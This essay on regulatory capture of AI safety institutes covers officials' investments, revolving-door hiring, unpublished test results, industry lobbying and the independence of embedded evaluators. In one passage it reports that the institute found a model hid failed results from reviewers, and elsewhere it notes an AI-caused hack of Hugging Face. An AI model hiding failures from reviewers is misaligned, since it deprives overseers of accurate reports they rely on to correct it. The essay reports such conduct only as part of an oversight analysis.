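Regulatory capture happens when a public body comes to serve the industry it is meant to check. In *Regulating Business by Independent Commission* (1955), the political scientist Marver Bernstein described a life cycle in which new agencies start out vigorous and drift towards the industry's view as public attention fades. The economist George Stigler went further in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), arguing that industries generally acquire regulation for themselves and that it is "designed and operated primarily for" their benefit. A rule may be worth millions to a company and a few pennies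 to each voter, so the company puts much more effort into influencing it than voters do.

Later writers wanted a stricter test, because a regulator can agree with an industry and still be right. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), Daniel Carpenter and David Moss reserved the term "capture" for cases where an industry's own deliberate actions repeatedly turn regulation away from the public interest. No published evidence about AISI seems to meet that standard. AISI isn't a regulator, so a company could influence only which tests AISI runs, what it publishes and what it tells ministers.

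Capture can happen through money, if officials or their government stand to gain from the industry's success. It can also happen when regulators come to see problems as the industry does because they move in the same circles and respect the same people. James Kwak, a law professor, called this cultural capture when writing about financial regulation in Carpenter and Moss's book. Dependence on information can also lead to capture, since a body that learns most of what it knows from a company may miss whatever the company leaves out.

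### Investments, personal and national

Taxpayers fund AISI, so it doesn't rely on the companies it tests for its budget. Its leaders' own investments could still have been a problem. Ian Hogarth, its chair, was an early backer of Anthropic and sold his stake after he joined, according to The New York Times. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023, and in May 2026 the newspaper said it could soon be worth $900 billion. At that price, an investment worth £10,000 in early 2023 would have grown to as much as £2.25 million, though the new shares Anthropic sold to later investors would have reduced that figure.

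Hogarth said selling his stake in Anthropic was "expensive" but right. The sale removed his financial interest, which a promise to stay out of decisions about Anthropic could not have done, since almost everything AISI does affects Anthropic or its competitors. But he sold after joining, so he held the stake for at least a short time while working for the government. A better rule would require officials to sell such stakes before they start work.

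The government's own interests are harder to deal with. Britain's AI industry was worth £5.8 billion in 2023, and TIME observed that the heads of the leading companies could expand it or take business elsewhere, which gave ministers a reason not to antagonise them. The science department, which housed AISI, signed the British memoranda with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which are mostly about growth and public services. A minister who hopes a company will open a bigger London office has a reason to dislike a damaging AISI report about that company. There is no public evidence that any minister has tried to suppress such a report.

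The same conflict exists in Washington on a larger scale. AI has been a major driver of recent American growth, and President Trump has made deals with technology companies that tie the economy more closely to their success, as the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (ABC News, 2026).

### People who have worked on both sides

AISI has hired well-known researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and its vice-chair, Jade Leung, once led OpenAI's governance team. They know how these companies test models and where the weak points are likely to be. They may also have friends there and share their former colleagues' ideas about which risks are serious and what a reasonable company does. Outsiders can't easily measure this influence, and the people affected may not notice it.

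Moves in the other direction have attracted more criticism. Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which spends public money on ambitious research, much of it involving AI. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that he was joining the company, and he planned to remain ARIA's chair. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, described the Anthropic job as a global lobbying role and called holding both posts "a clear conflict of interest".

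McDonald (2026), the science minister, set out the dates in his reply to her. Officials learned of Clifford's plans on 31 July and in August agreed safeguards under which he would stay out of decisions that could benefit Anthropic and could not use what he learned at ARIA to help the company. The appointment became public on 2 September, and four days later Clifford decided to resign from ARIA. He was to stay until 6 November while the government looked for a successor. During that time ARIA also could not agree any partnership with Anthropic, and it had to report to the department every fortnight on how it was using the safeguards.

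ARIA doesn't test frontier models, so the case isn't direct evidence about AISI, but it does show how officials handle this kind of conflict. They thought they could manage it with private safeguards, and that arrangement ended within days of the public learning about the job. *Matt Clifford quits ARIA* (Stan, 2026) reports that MPs wanted to know how officials had cleared the conflict.

Rishi Sunak, who founded AISI, planned to become a senior adviser to Anthropic after leaving office, and Paul Christiano went from the American centre to the OpenAI Foundation's board. *What the AI Industry Gains from Hiring Former Biden Officials* (Dardari, 2026) describes such hiring as one of the industry's tools for getting weak regulation and lucrative contracts. Dardari works for the Revolving Door Project, which campaigns against corporate influence on government.

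A job move alone can't prove that charge. Christiano's place on OpenAI's safety committee may make the company more careful. The greater danger may come before the move, when an official who hopes to work for a company is deciding how hard to test its models.

### Results that stay private

AISI keeps much of its research private and shares it only with certain government agencies and companies. There are good security reasons for this, but it also spares companies embarrassment. When AISI's testers got a chatbot to explain how to make anthrax in front of a New York Times reporter, the newspaper agreed for safety reasons not to name the chatbot. Naming it might have sent would-be attackers to the weakest product, but customers would also have learned which company made it.

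The American centre has stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). In August, Congress began asking why reports on the safety of certain AI systems had suddenly stopped. The centre's officials now report informally to the White House, and critics fear that someone could alter or mute its findings to please the technology industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money, and both outcomes are possible.

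The testing framework that the White House wrote over the summer is also secret. *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026) reported a lawsuit against federal agencies and allegations that the framework could be used to hide corruption. Outsiders cannot properly judge those allegations until the framework is published.

These American cases don't fit the usual account of capture well, because an institute's own government could pressure it even if every company were happy to see its results. But if the government wants the industry to do well, the public loses the same information as it would under capture.

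### Do executives' warnings shape the rules?

The leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI called for regulation and outside testing in September 2026. Experts, analysts and former government evaluators told the Associated Press that the companies appeared to be seeking public favour and trying to set the terms of their own safety rules. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, and American midterm elections were weeks away.

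Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the financial data company PitchBook, thought the largest companies were using safety to build "a wall or a moat" against smaller competitors. He argued in Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic and OpenAI seek to shape how AI’s controlled* (2026) that the large companies could attract investors and deals for computing power by presenting themselves as the safest choice.

Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, told the Associated Press that talk of future catastrophe draws attention away from present harms, such as the use of AI in weapons that already kill people. Her criticism is relevant to safety institutes because AISI concentrates on cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, loss of control and manipulation, most of which the companies also warn about. The overlap might come from a shared outlook, though a government would probably worry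 about biological weapons whatever AI executives thought of them.

Anthropic answered that it had been calling for regulation for several years. OpenAI's spokesperson, Liz Bourgeois, pointed to a recent pause in training its strongest models and said that developing AI safely "starts with what companies like ours do ourselves".

These answers show that the companies have done more than talk, but not what their motives are, because an executive can sincerely fear the technology and still prefer rules that suit his company. The rules the companies propose are more useful evidence. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) summarised a framework from OpenAI that would put recent safety laws from California, New York and Illinois into federal law and then override the states. The framework would also strengthen CAISI and make it the government's main evaluator of frontier models.

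OpenAI's request for a stronger examiner suggests that it accepts some scrutiny, but it would also benefit from dealing with one federal body instead of several states, especially if that body still relied on voluntary agreements. Ministers and members of Congress can accept an executive's evidence about the risks and still have someone else draft the rules.

### Signs that the institutes still criticise

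AISI has published findings that must have been unwelcome to the companies. It reported that GPT-6.2 Astra hid failed results from reviewers, even though OpenAI had just given AISI early access to the model and the White House had only recently dropped its objection to such tests. AISI's directors were also blunt in their November letter to the prime minister. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in pre-release tests.

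AISI's public criticism tends to be about models and safeguards, however. Examples of AISI saying that a company was wrong to release a model, or that its safety case was weak, are harder to find. The non-profit METR has made this kind of criticism in its reviews of Anthropic's risk report. AISI may be equally blunt with companies in private, and judging releases isn't part of its job. But criticism of a company's release decisions or safety case is the kind most likely to start a quarrel.

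An institute would also have difficulty finding staff with no connection to the industry. Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* argues that enforcement means little if the only people able to audit AI systems work for the companies being regulated. One answer is for government to hire some of those people, even if they remain loyal to their former employers.

An institute that avoided close contact with companies would be more independent, but it would know much less. Outside testers usually get a model shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that this is too late to catch an accident like OpenAI's hack of Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development. Some of the worst risks may arise while a company uses a model internally. Many also depend on the company's procedures, such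 as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model, which testers can't see by questioning the finished product. Apollo has an interest in this argument because it wants to work inside AI companies, but it is right about the timing.

### Rules an institute could adopt now

AISI could put different people in charge of managing company relations and testing models. One team would negotiate access and schedules without seeing draft findings, and the testers would write their reports without worrying about the next agreement. The testers would still need to speak to company engineers to get safeguards repaired. The director would still be responsible for both teams, which is the weak point of this arrangement. The American centre would find the separation harder, because it is small and has to be both industry's main contact in government and the tester of its models.

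Publication rules would probably do more. If an institute had to publish a summary of every test within, say, 90 days, its director would no longer have to choose between publishing a damaging finding and keeping future access, and a company couldn't reasonably blame the director for following the rule. The company could still ask the institute to remove details that would help an attacker. The summary would also need to be informative, or an institute could satisfy the rule by publishing only its least troubling numbers. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends that evaluators explain why they developed a test, which risks it covers and the contexts to which the results apply.

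Some companies might respond by sharing less, so it would be better for several institutes to adopt the same rule together. That way, a company couldn't favour the institute that says the least.

Cooling-off periods require officials to wait before joining a company they have dealt with. Former British ministers already face a two-year ban on lobbying the government. A similar ban on taking any job in the industry would make AISI's recruitment problem worse, because many of its researchers gave up far higher pay for what some call a "tour of duty" and expect to go back. A narrower rule would let them take industry jobs but stop them from dealing with AISI on their new employer's behalf for a year or two. Researchers should also have to tell AISI when they start job talks with a company, and immediately stop testing its models.

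Recruits from industry also need rules. They should sell their shares, as Hogarth did, and leave decisions about their former employer to colleagues. The second rule would have to be temporary, because at AISI it could keep some of the most senior people out of decisions about OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

Publishing records of meetings between officials and executives would cost little. British departments already publish lists of ministers' meetings with outside organisations, and AISI could do the same for its directors, adding the subject and any request the company made. This would help outsiders spot a rule that closely followed a private conversation. The records wouldn't reveal what people said in an unrecorded phone call, and a vague entry such as "to discuss AI safety" would be of little use.

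### Money that nobody can use as leverage

Stable public funding would protect an institute from hostile ministers as well as from companies. AISI's budget is fairly generous but depends on each government's spending decisions. Representative Jay Obernolte's bill, which Roll Call reported on in June, would authorise funding for the American centre, but Congress would still have to appropriate the money. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. This doesn't make the centre dependent on OpenAI, but an institute whose budget relied on an AI company's lobbying would have a new reason to keep that company happy.

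Private auditors have a more direct problem, because a company can choose who audits it. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes that companies pay fees into a common system and that a federal clearinghouse accredit auditors and assign them to companies. An auditor would then have less reason to please a particular client.

This proposal is a good answer to companies choosing their own examiners. But companies would join the fee system voluntarily, and those with the most to hide might stay out. The clearinghouse would also be a federal body. Garcia and Siegel Singh, who proposed the clearinghouse, argue that recent Supreme Court decisions have left federal agencies more exposed to partisan influence. They would need to protect the clearinghouse from that influence.

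### Independent experts inside companies

In September 2026 more than 100 people, including the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The signatories want evaluators to have the same access as a company's senior risk staff and to be able to speak directly to its board. They also want evaluators to have no other significant business with the company and their pay not to depend on what they find. The company could remove only certain kinds of information from the evaluators' reports, within a time limit, and could not sue them in retaliation. Their funding would continue even after an unflattering report.

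The companies have begun to act on parts of this. Anthropic has brought in METR and is working with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, and the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators should hold no shares in the company they examine and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture helps businesses adopt AI, so whether it meets the signatories' condition depends on how much other business it does with Anthropic.

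On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including METR and Apollo. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors but judged that the agreements fell short of the employee-level access Altman had promised in September.

Two critics doubt that the evaluators are independent enough. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, concludes that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it works from a research centre that also hosts company staff. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. He also thinks METR has too few people and points out that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has.

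In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) traces the funding behind the forum. Many of its twelve member organisations belong to a network that grew with money from effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with donations and has long supported work on AI risk. Some of the billionaires who provided that money have also invested in AI companies. Staff also move around the network. Page Hedley, who runs the standards group Guidelight and signed the forum's letter, has worked for OpenAI and for a charity that funds AI safety work. Bak-Coleman asks how people would feel if investors in oil companies paid for the groups that inspected those companies.

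Neither critic shows that these ties changed a finding, and METR was quite critical in its review of Anthropic's risk report. But the test in METR's own policy is whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details would have "materially less trust" in its work. METR deserves credit for disclosing its ties, but they remain, and many reasonable people might trust its work materially less because of them.

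The evaluators' findings also have to affect what companies do. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluation "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if companies give their findings little weight. It proposes that each company make specific safety claims, and that evaluators try to prove or disprove them and report publicly on the results. A company would find it harder to ignore a published finding that one of its claims was false.

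Amodei has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks, but Anthropic can end METR's access, whereas a bank can't remove its supervisor. AISI's own staff could do the job with public money and without the charities' ties to investors. But they would still need the company's permission, and after a year of sharing an office with its engineers they might start to share its views. AISI could reduce that risk by moving them to a different company every year or so and having colleagues who had never worked there review their reports.
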